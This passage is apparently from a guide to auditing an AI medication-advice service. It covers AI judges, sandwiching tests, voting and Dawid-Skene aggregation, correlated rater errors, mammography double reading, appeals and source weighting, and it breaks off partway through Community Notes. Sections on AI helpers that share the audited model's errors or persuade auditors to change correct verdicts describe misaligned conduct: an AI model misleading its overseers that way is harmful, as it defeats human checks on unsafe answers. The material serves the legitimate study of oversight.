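A judge that matches a panel also repeats its mistakes. Suppose the panel flags 70% of harmful answers. A judge that copied every verdict would have an alpha of 1 but would miss 300 of the week's 1,000 harmful answers. A judge that flagged only 80% of the harmful answers the panel flags, and no others, would miss 440. A judge that correctly caught faults the panel had missed would have lower agreement with the panel. Seeded cases, whose correct verdicts do not depend on the panel's opinion, can tell these judges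 apart.

People still have to write the rubric, settle the cases it does not cover and check a sample of the judge's ratings. That last task is difficult. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI judge's output on teaching videos and had experts check it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct output. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the judge was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%), so recognising an error often did not lead them to act on it.

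### The sandwiching test

To test whether any of this help works, an organiser needs cases that the auditors cannot judge alone but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test, called sandwiching, in 2021. The AI system sits between people who know less than it does and experts who can check it. The non-experts judge its work with AI help but without consulting the experts, and the organiser then compares their judgments with the experts' answers. For the medication service, pharmacy students could judge answers with an assistant's help, and senior pharmacists could score the students' judgments.

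If the students' verdicts come close to the experts', the same help might also work for experts facing outputs that nobody can check. This is an extrapolation, because the test requires an answer key.

The organiser should also measure how well the students do alone and how well they would do by accepting all of the AI system's answers. In a 2022 test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model beat both baselines. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this success. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants would have scored well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy takes no skill at catching the model's errors, and it helps less as models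 learn the facts that people used to supply.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own to test for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, and few participants could be expected to know the answers. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its initial answers were right on 75% of the questions.

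In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions. They guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat. In the second study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's reasoned answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to research. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI output.

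| Experiment | Help | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Chat with GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both options, then the chat | 73% |
| Second | GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus AI-written research questions | 73% |
| Second, separate group | Web research only | 73% |

Someone who accepted every initial AI answer would have scored 75%, and no group's average was higher. In the first experiment, help raised participants' accuracy from an initial 55%, but they did significantly worse overall than the model alone. Those who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs a new test.

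Each of the 192 participants in the first experiment had one question that the model initially answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the chat. In 40, or about one in five of the model's errors, the participant questioned the model and either exposed a contradiction or pieced together the answer.

In the second experiment, looking for evidence online made the bias worse. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. An auditor who confirms true claims about ibuprofen could make the same mistake.

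The AI-written research questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. The two best people in the group without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its scores can't show that people do better alone.

Both models date from 2023. A current model would probably answer more of these questions correctly, so auditors who deferred to it would be right more often. Its remaining errors could be harder to catch, because questioning exposes a mistake only if the model contradicts itself.

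### A helper that is wrong or too persuasive

The main objection to AI help is that the assisting AI may make the same errors as the system under audit, and so confirm them. It may also persuade an auditor to change a correct verdict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how persuasive current models can be. The preprint, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, covers 18,978 text conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters. In a fundraising test, AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

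The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

The study did not take place in an audit. The models were instructed to persuade, and the participants were members of the public who had no rubric and were not asked to find errors, so it does not measure how often an assistant would mislead a pharmacist. The results still give an organiser a reason to keep critiques short, because the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an auditor records her verdict within minutes,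 too soon for that fading to help.

Auditors can choose an assistant from a different model family, which is less likely to repeat the audited model's errors, as the earlier comparison of Llama and Qwen models suggested. Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a single model or family judge itself, and suggest pooling several judges. Their own evidence that models favour their own outputs is unclear. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians most closely on conversations in which GPT-4o was also the chatbot, with an alpha of 0.92, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most on those conversations. Even models from different companies may have learned the same error from the same websites.

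Citations let the auditor check the assistant's claims instead of trusting them, though the dermatology experiment described earlier is a reason to read the cited passages closely.

An unaided comparison group can show whether the help improves the audit. The organiser assigns auditors at random to work with or without the assistant, gives both groups the same seeded cases, and compares sensitivity and specificity separately, because a rise in overall accuracy could come entirely from fewer false alarms. Reliably detecting an improvement in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.80 takes about 290 verdicts on faulty cases in each group, and more if a few auditors supply them all. The organiser should repeat the comparison after the auditors have used the assistant for a while, because the workers in Jain's study stopped benefiting as they gained practice.

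## Combining verdicts and acting on them

When several auditors judge the same answer, the organiser needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The simplest rule is a majority vote, for which the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. A majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if each voter is right more often than chance and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

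### What a vote gains if errors are independent

If three pharmacists judge each answer separately, the majority flags it when all three do or when exactly two do. With a sensitivity Se of 0.70 for each pharmacist:

majority sensitivity = Se³ + 3 × Se² × (1 − Se) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation raises specificity from 0.95 to 0.993. The organiser can also choose a different quorum, with these results for the random sample of 2,000 answers:

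| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful answers flagged, of 20 | Sound answers flagged, of 1,980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 0.70 | 0.95 | 14 | 99 |
| Any one of three | 0.973 | 0.857 | 19 | 282 |
| Two of three | 0.784 | 0.993 | 16 | 14 |
| All three | 0.343 | 0.9999 | 7 | Fewer than 1 |

The majority vote mainly removes false alarms. About half of its flags are right, compared with one in eight for a single auditor, but it finds only two more harmful answers. It also takes 6,000 reviews instead of 2,000. If the panel had time for only 2,000 reviews, it could cover about 667 answers and would flag about 5 harmful ones.

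If one reviewer's flag is enough, the three-person panel catches almost all harmful answers but also flags one sound answer in seven. Requiring all three reviewers to flag an answer makes the panel's flags almost always right, but it then misses two out of three harmful answers.

The competence condition requires each pharmacist to be better than chance on harmful and sound answers separately, because overall accuracy is a poor guide when faults are rare. If each of three pharmacists catches only 40% of missing warnings, a majority vote will catch about 35%, so voting makes the audit worse at catching the faults that auditors find hardest.

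### Why auditors make the same mistakes

Separate voting stops auditors from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists common causes that push voters in the same direction, such as shared evidence, concepts, methods, and working conditions like noise or heat. An outdated guideline that all the pharmacists use is one such cause.

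In a variant of the running example, four in five harmful answers have an ordinary fault, which each pharmacist catches 85% of the time. The rest have a fault that the outdated guideline hides, which each catches 10% of the time. Average sensitivity is still 0.70, but a majority of three catches 75.7% of harmful answers instead of 78.4%, and no panel, however large, can catch more than 80%. Adding pharmacists makes the panel more likely to miss the hidden faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem that a very large group does only as well as its shared evidence and circumstances allow.

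Statisticians measure the loss as an effective number of raters. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five raters at r = 0.4 are equivalent to 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9, independent raters. A hundred are equivalent to slightly less than 2.5, and adding more raters can never raise the equivalent above 1/r, which is 2.5.

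The formula is exact for averages, such as the mean of several equally variable harm scores. For votes it is only approximate, because the result also depends on which answers the shared errors affect. In the example with the outdated guideline, the correlation between two pharmacists' misses is about 0.43. The correlation would be the same if the pharmacists all copied one colleague on a random 43% of harmful answers and judged the others independently, but a very large panel would then catch 87% of harmful answers instead of 80%.

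### How much shared errors cost in practice

In one of several recent measurements of panels of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged how the second sentence in each pair related to the first, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

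Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of sentence tasks as Kohli and found that 32 judges supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also found that the most accurate models never made the best small panel. Replacing one or two strong but redundant members with weaker models that made different errors slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

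Human panels may lose less to correlation between their members. Kohli estimates that ten of the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate is based on labels drawn at random from the pooled answers, as if annotators were interchangeable, so it can't capture habits that particular people share. The verdicts of pharmacists who trained at the same school, for example, could easily be more correlated.

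An organiser who measures the correlation between auditors' verdicts has to do so separately for harmful and sound answers, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does for repeated AI judgements. Otherwise, good auditors who agree because they are both right will appear to share errors. In the mixed sample described earlier, where 12% of answers were harmful, two auditors' verdicts would have a correlation of 0.40 even if their errors were independent, because both flag harmful answers more often than sound ones.

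### Weighting auditors with the Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts every auditor equally. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which this gives the lowest possible error. Majority voting is less suitable when auditors err in different ways, for example when one raises many false alarms and another misses many faults.

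The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an alternative in 1979. Their algorithm estimates the auditors' error rates and the correct labels together, without an answer key:

1. Guess the true label of each answer, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate the base rate and each auditor's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is harmful.
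4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the algorithm compares how well two explanations fit the votes:

H = base rate × Se for each auditor who flagged × (1 − Se) for each who passed

S = (1 − base rate) × (1 − Sp) for each auditor who flagged × Sp for each who passed

probability harmful = H / (H + S)

In the mixed sample, an answer that one auditor flags and two pass has a 16% probability of being harmful. If the algorithm estimates that the flagging auditor's specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the probability rises to 49%. A majority vote would pass the answer in both cases. An organiser could repeat the calculation after each new verdict, as the labelling system *CrowdAgent* (2025) does, and call in another auditor only while the probability remains close to the decision threshold.

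*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid–Skene algorithm when several annotators label the same items and probably have their own systematic biases. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares it with majority voting in a simulation. Each item had three simulated annotators, who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, and two of the twelve annotators in the pool were adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels and majority voting 79.4%. In a version without adversarial annotators, where errors did not depend on the true label, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

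The algorithm's main weakness is shared error, because it assumes auditors err independently once the true label is fixed. If three of five pharmacists learned the same outdated dose limit, step 1 will treat their answer as correct. Step 2 will then rate the other two as unreliable, and step 3 will give them less weight. Each repetition reinforces the mistake. On one of Kohli's datasets, the algorithm was right 70.7% of the time, below the simple majority's 72.0%. On another it did better than the majority, at 89.5% against 88.7%, but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

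A second problem is that faults are rare. A random sample of 2,000 answers contains only about 20 harmful ones, too few to estimate any auditor's sensitivity well, especially if each auditor sees only some of them. Seeded cases help with both problems because their labels do not come from the panel.

### Voting, discussion and adjudication

Majority voting fails when only one auditor notices a decisive fact. If one of three pharmacists sees that the patient has kidney disease and the other two overlook it, they will outvote her.

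Discussion can correct this, because she can point to the kidney value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when members share their sources, each of them judges from more evidence, but their judgements also become more alike. The group may then settle on the view of its most senior or most confident member. An organiser can keep most of the benefit of discussion by collecting separate verdicts first, opening discussion only on cases where the verdicts differ, and requiring anyone who changes sides to name the evidence that persuaded them.

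Adjudication sends an answer to another reviewer when two auditors disagree. Two auditors judging 2,000 answers would disagree on about 196 of them, and 188 of those answers would be sound. If a third auditor with the same abilities settles the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of three, but it takes about 4,200 reviews instead of 6,000. With a more expert adjudicator, who has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the panel would end up with about 17 correct flags and 7 false alarms.

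An adjudicator cannot help with harmful answers that both auditors pass. In this example, the sample contains about two of them, and it would contain more if the auditors tended to make the same errors.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening programmes have tested these arrangements on a large scale. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Cancer is about as rare there as harmful answers are in the running example, at six or seven detected cases per 1,000 women. Unlike most audits of AI answers, these programmes can also count many of their misses, because they record interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening.

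Countries differ in what they do when the two readers disagree:

| Programme | Women | When readers disagree | Recalled if either flag sufficed | Actually recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Netherlands | 99,013 | Recall the woman | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| England | 805,206 | Arbitration | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Norway | 487,118 | Discussion, with a third reader if needed | 10.3% | 4.1% |

The Dutch programme follows the "any one flag suffices" rule. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first reader found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms, and the second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms. That is about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first reader. Coolen and colleagues consider this acceptable, but note that the extra invasive tumours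 were more often low-grade and that some small tumours of this kind might never have harmed the woman.

These figures also show that the two readers' errors were far from independent. The first reader caught 71% of the 866 cancers found at screening or in the following two years, and missed 250. An equally good second reader who erred independently would have caught about 178 of those 250, but the actual second reader caught 82. Much of the gap probably comes from cancers that were not visible on the images rather than from the readers' habits. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, cite reviews in which only 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier images. Similarly, a second pharmacist cannot spot a risk that depends on a fact missing from the record.

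In English breast cancer screening, an arbitrator or group settles disagreements between the two readers. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, studied a year of data from 33 centres. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and arbitration lowered the final rate to 4.08%. Radiology Business reports that the second reader found cancers the first had missed, which made up more than 8% of the roughly 7,000 detected. Double reading with arbitration can therefore produce fewer recalls and find more cancers than a single reader, but it requires extra reading.

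In the Norwegian study, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the image in 23% of the cancers found at screening. Requiring both to flag it, instead of discussing the case, would have missed those cancers. After discussion, radiologists cleared 30,242 women whom at least one reader had flagged, and 117 of them (about one in 260) had an interval cancer within two years. Not all of those cancers were visible at the time, and many of the 30,242 women had raised only mild suspicion, because even a score of "probably benign" triggers a discussion. Most interval cancers, 735 of 911, occurred in women whom both readers had passed, and better discussion could not have helped them because their cases were never discussed.

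The choice of second reader also matters. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of film mammograms, found that double reading with discussion raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, accounted for 25 of the 37 additional cancers detected.

### Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a Dutch comparison of second readers who knew the first reader's decision with those who did not. Hiding the decision raised the programme's sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1% and its recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screenings.

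That programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. When researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, hidden reading found more cancers (6.8 per 1,000 against 6.3) with slightly fewer recalls (2.2% against 2.3%), though nobody tested that difference statistically. Hidden reading is still not universal. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, European guidelines make no recommendation on it, and British reporting systems let second readers look up the first reader's decision.

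For an AI audit, the Dutch result supports collecting verdicts separately. It also suggests adjudicating disagreements, since otherwise every additional disagreement becomes a flag.

### The MASAI trial of AI-supported reading

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every image needs two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

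Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that interval cancers fell. The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening finds, so it also rises if screening finds more slow-growing ones.

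Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%. An organiser could copy the design by assigning two auditors to answers that a filter marks as risky and one to the rest. However, the trial does not show how much of its result came from this division of labour, because radiologists in the AI group also had help with detection.

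### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

The Dutch and English rules imply different views of how many false alarms one extra cancer is worth. An organiser can make that choice explicit. Blocking an answer is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm of wrongly blocking a sound one, which happens when:

probability harmful > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

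If missing a harmful answer is as bad as wrongly blocking 20 sound ones, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. How many flags it takes to pass that threshold depends on where the answer came from. With three independent auditors, the probabilities are:

| Flags out of three | Randomly drawn answer (1% harmful) | Answer marked by the filter (16% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| One | 1.4% | 21% |
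| Two | 38% | 92% |
| Three | 97% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 4.8%, a random answer needs two flags to be blocked and a marked answer needs only one. Using the same quorum for both would block too many sound random answers or let through too many harmful marked ones. When auditors share errors, each additional flag is weaker evidence, so the figures for two and three flags are too high for most real panels. Some decentralised networks weight votes by the money each auditor has at stake, but they still have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

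The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the fault and the remedy. A possible fatal interaction justifies a lower threshold for acting than a possible stomach ache. Adding a warning to an answer is less disruptive than blocking it, so it needs less evidence, while suspending the whole service needs much more. The organiser should agree with clinicians and patients on how to weigh these harms before the verdicts arrive, because people who already know the vote can choose a threshold that gives the result they want.

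### Appeals

Even after a majority vote, about half the flags in the random sample are wrong, so the people affected need a way to challenge them. A patient may want an answer that the panel has withheld. A developer may have evidence that a flagged dose is correct. An outvoted auditor may think her colleagues missed something.

A useful appeal goes to a reviewer who took no part in the first verdict and who sees the case, the auditors' written reasons and any new evidence. The organiser sets a deadline and records the outcome next to the original votes, which are still needed to estimate the auditors' error rates. A patient with an urgent question should be able to speak to a pharmacist in the meantime.

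Appeals mostly correct false alarms, because a developer will not appeal against a pass and a patient who believes a harmful answer has no reason to contest it. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the panel's error rate, since people appeal when they expect to win. The organiser can correct for both the missed harms and the skewed estimate by sending the reviewer who decides appeals a random selection of uncontested verdicts, including passes.

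Overruled flags deserve particular attention. In Norwegian cancer screening, women whose flags were dismissed after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both readers had passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up. In an AI audit, the organiser could recheck dismissed flags when a guideline changes or someone complains.

### Training on divided labels

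Developers can also use the verdicts to train the system, often through a reward model trained to score answers as the auditors would. A small panel can have a large influence this way. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. They also cite a review that found that most major papers on training with human feedback report no agreement statistics, so readers often cannot tell how much the labellers disagreed.

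If two pharmacists flag an answer and one passes it, developers can record the split in three ways.

A majority label records the answer as harmful. This is simple, and it works well if the third pharmacist dissented by mistake. But the label doesn't record the dissent, so the model receives the same signal as from a unanimous verdict.

When two of three experts flag an answer as harmful, a label distribution records that two-thirds flagged it. In training, the model does best by predicting a probability of 0.67, so it can learn which kinds of answer divide experts. The developers still need a threshold to turn that probability into an action. Three votes are also a very rough measure of opinion in a profession. After a two-to-one split, the true share who would flag the answer could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. AI judges are a weak substitute for more people. In the study by Li and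 colleagues, 32 AI judges together matched the distribution of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

Jury learning, which the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses each auditor's past verdicts to train a model that predicts how that auditor would judge a new answer. Developers then choose the make-up of a jury, for example two hospital pharmacists and one community pharmacist, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of auditors who fit that description. If the dissenter was the community pharmacist and the developers choose a jury with two community pharmacists, the predicted verdict may change from harmful to sound. The method needs many labels from each auditor, and someone has to choose the jury and defend that choice. If the panel has only one community pharmacist, the model cannot separate her profession's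 outlook from her own habits.

The best option depends on whether reviewers split because of a mistake or a lasting professional disagreement, and repeated cases can help show which. Where a current guideline gives the answer, the adjudicated label is better than any of the three. A model trained to treat ibuprofen with warfarin as two-thirds likely to be dangerous would learn to hedge about an interaction pharmacists can look up. For a reply to someone in distress, where three psychiatrists may each have a defensible view, a distribution or a jury keeps information that a majority label would discard.

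## Auditing the weight a system gives its sources

When a panel flags a bad answer, developers can correct it, but the source behind it may still cause errors in other answers. If the medication service relies too heavily on a forum where people swap tips on painkillers, auditors could flag its advice on ibuprofen one week and on aspirin the next without reaching the cause. Auditing the source weights can remove many such errors at once, but a wrong rating can also introduce many, because it affects every answer that draws on that source.

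### Explicit and implicit weights

Many AI services search for documents before they answer. A retrieval component scores the passages it finds and sends the best few to a language model, which writes the answer. Source weights can be explicit here, for example as a multiplier:

passage score = relevance to the question × source multiplier

A forum post with a relevance of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.5 scores 0.45. A guideline passage with a relevance of 0.6 and a multiplier of 1.5 scores 0.90, so it ranks above the forum post. Auditors can inspect the multipliers, the list of blocked sites and the log of retrieved passages. They can also change a multiplier, rerun last week's questions and see which answers change.

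Other weights are implicit in the language model. Developers choose which websites go into the training data, which pages to filter out and how often to repeat the rest. These choices shape billions of numerical parameters, none of which records how much weight the model gives a hospital guideline. Auditors therefore have to infer the implicit weights from the model's outputs. They can't ignore these weights, because blocking a forum in the search index does not remove what the model learned from it in training.

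Auditors can infer the implicit weight a system gives a source by keeping the content the same and changing the source label. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) showed 12 language models two news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only content would favour neither outlet. The larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings of outlets were similar.

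Some preferences were sensible. When the researchers attached journal names to research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name but only 53% that used its X handle.

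In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the source labels noticeably changed which articles they selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference and sometimes strengthened it. The preferences they stated when asked directly also did not reliably predict their choices. An organiser should therefore test the system under realistic conditions instead of asking it which sources it trusts.

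The 12 models were mostly small and from 2024 and 2025, so current systems may weight sources differently, but the method still applies. For the medication service, developers could insert the same passage about ibuprofen into the retrieved documents twice, once under the hospital's name and once under the forum's. If the advice changes with the name across many such pairs, auditors can judge whether the difference is justified.

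### Which sources AI answers cite

Citations are easier to collect. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from conversations that users had with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9% of them went to news outlets:

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
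| To high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. The quality scores come from a combined set of expert ratings, described below, which does not cover every outlet. The political scores reflect whether Democratic or Republican voters share an outlet's stories more, so they measure its audience, not the slant of its articles.

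Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which a user chose between two answers that both cited news. The choice was not significantly associated with either the quality or the political leaning of the outlets, so user satisfaction is a poor substitute for an audit of sources.

Two later studies looked beyond news. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems it compared. OpenAI's Search GPT cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries and Google's AI Overviews for 28%, while it appeared in ordinary Google results for 81%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) grouped the 25 sites that AI search engines cited most by type. Government sites received 33.0% of the citations to those 25 sites, academic sources 14.6% and social media 8.8%.

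A citation count is only a rough measure of a source's weight, because a system may cite a guideline but base its advice on something else. To check, developers can remove the cited passage and run the question again. If the answers stay the same across many questions, the source probably has less influence than the citations suggest. But another source may have supplied the same facts, so auditors need to check the remaining sources.

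### How Google, Wikipedia and news-rating services judge sources

Google runs one of the largest systems in which people rate sources. *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), from the search-marketing site TheGuideX, reports that about 16,000 raters work from a 182-page handbook. In a typical test, Google shows a rater two sets of search results, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change. The rater judges how well the pages in each set match the query.

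The handbook sets stricter standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where a bad page could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or harm society. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022) describes how Google redefined the category around potential harm and made expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness crucial for it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content* reports that the September 2025 edition added election and voting information. Advice on combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner would clearly belong in the category.

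The ratings do not directly change Google's rankings, so giving a page the lowest score does not push it down the results. Their effect is indirect: Google uses them to measure whether its ranking systems work, and a change to those systems that does well may then move many pages. Keeping the effect indirect limits the damage that one careless or dishonest rater can do, but it also means that a rater who finds a dangerous page cannot remove it by rating it. An audit that copies this design therefore needs a separate channel for urgent faults.

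Wikipedia's editors rate sources by public discussion. They keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability has come up repeatedly. Editors normally add a source after at least two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment. An editor summarises the arguments and assigns a status, such as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable or deprecated. Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source. The status can depend on the subject. For example, the list rates Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other news.

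The list covers several hundred sources, a tiny fraction of those that Wikipedia cites, and a source's absence from it is not evidence of good or bad quality. It is useful to an auditor mainly because every entry links to the arguments behind it, and editors can reopen a discussion when a source changes. But participants in these discussions are self-selected, so they may not represent Wikipedia's editors or its readers.

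Professional rating services use paid staff. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 5 for naming the people who produce its content. The journalists ask a site for comment before marking it down, and editors review the result. Ad Fontes Media is closer to a panel. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ad Fontes's trained analysts, chosen for their differing politics, score samples of articles from each outlet for political bias.

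### How far raters agree about news outlets

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether ordinary people could judge the quality of news sources in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two experiments, 1,010 Americans said how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted each one. The sites included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories.

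Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds of site. When the researchers gave each party equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Most of that agreement could come from telling the three kinds of site apart, which is easier than ranking reputable outlets.

The ratings became less useful when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who did not know an outlet. People tend to distrust unfamiliar sites, and many of the unfamiliar sites were untrustworthy. The same tendency would lower the ratings of an excellent drug database that few patients have heard of, so lay ratings are a weak basis for weighting specialist medical sources.

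Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that the ratings generally correlated highly. They combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 sites using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that best summarises several related ones. Yang's table uses these scores.

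High correlation means that the experts rank outlets in a similar order, but they may still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in different places. The ratings are also not all independent, because one of the lists, the Iffy index, draws on the ratings of another, Media Bias/Fact Check.

### Community Notes as a distributed alternative

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, has no central list of trusted sources. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Raters assess sources only as part of judging a note. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 79.6% of English notes contained a link. They also cite research in which a link raised a note's chance of approval, while a source that seemed politically biased lowered it.

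The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and at first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group with one political outlook could therefore approve its own notes. In March 2022 the company switched to the model in Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), *Birdwatch*:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

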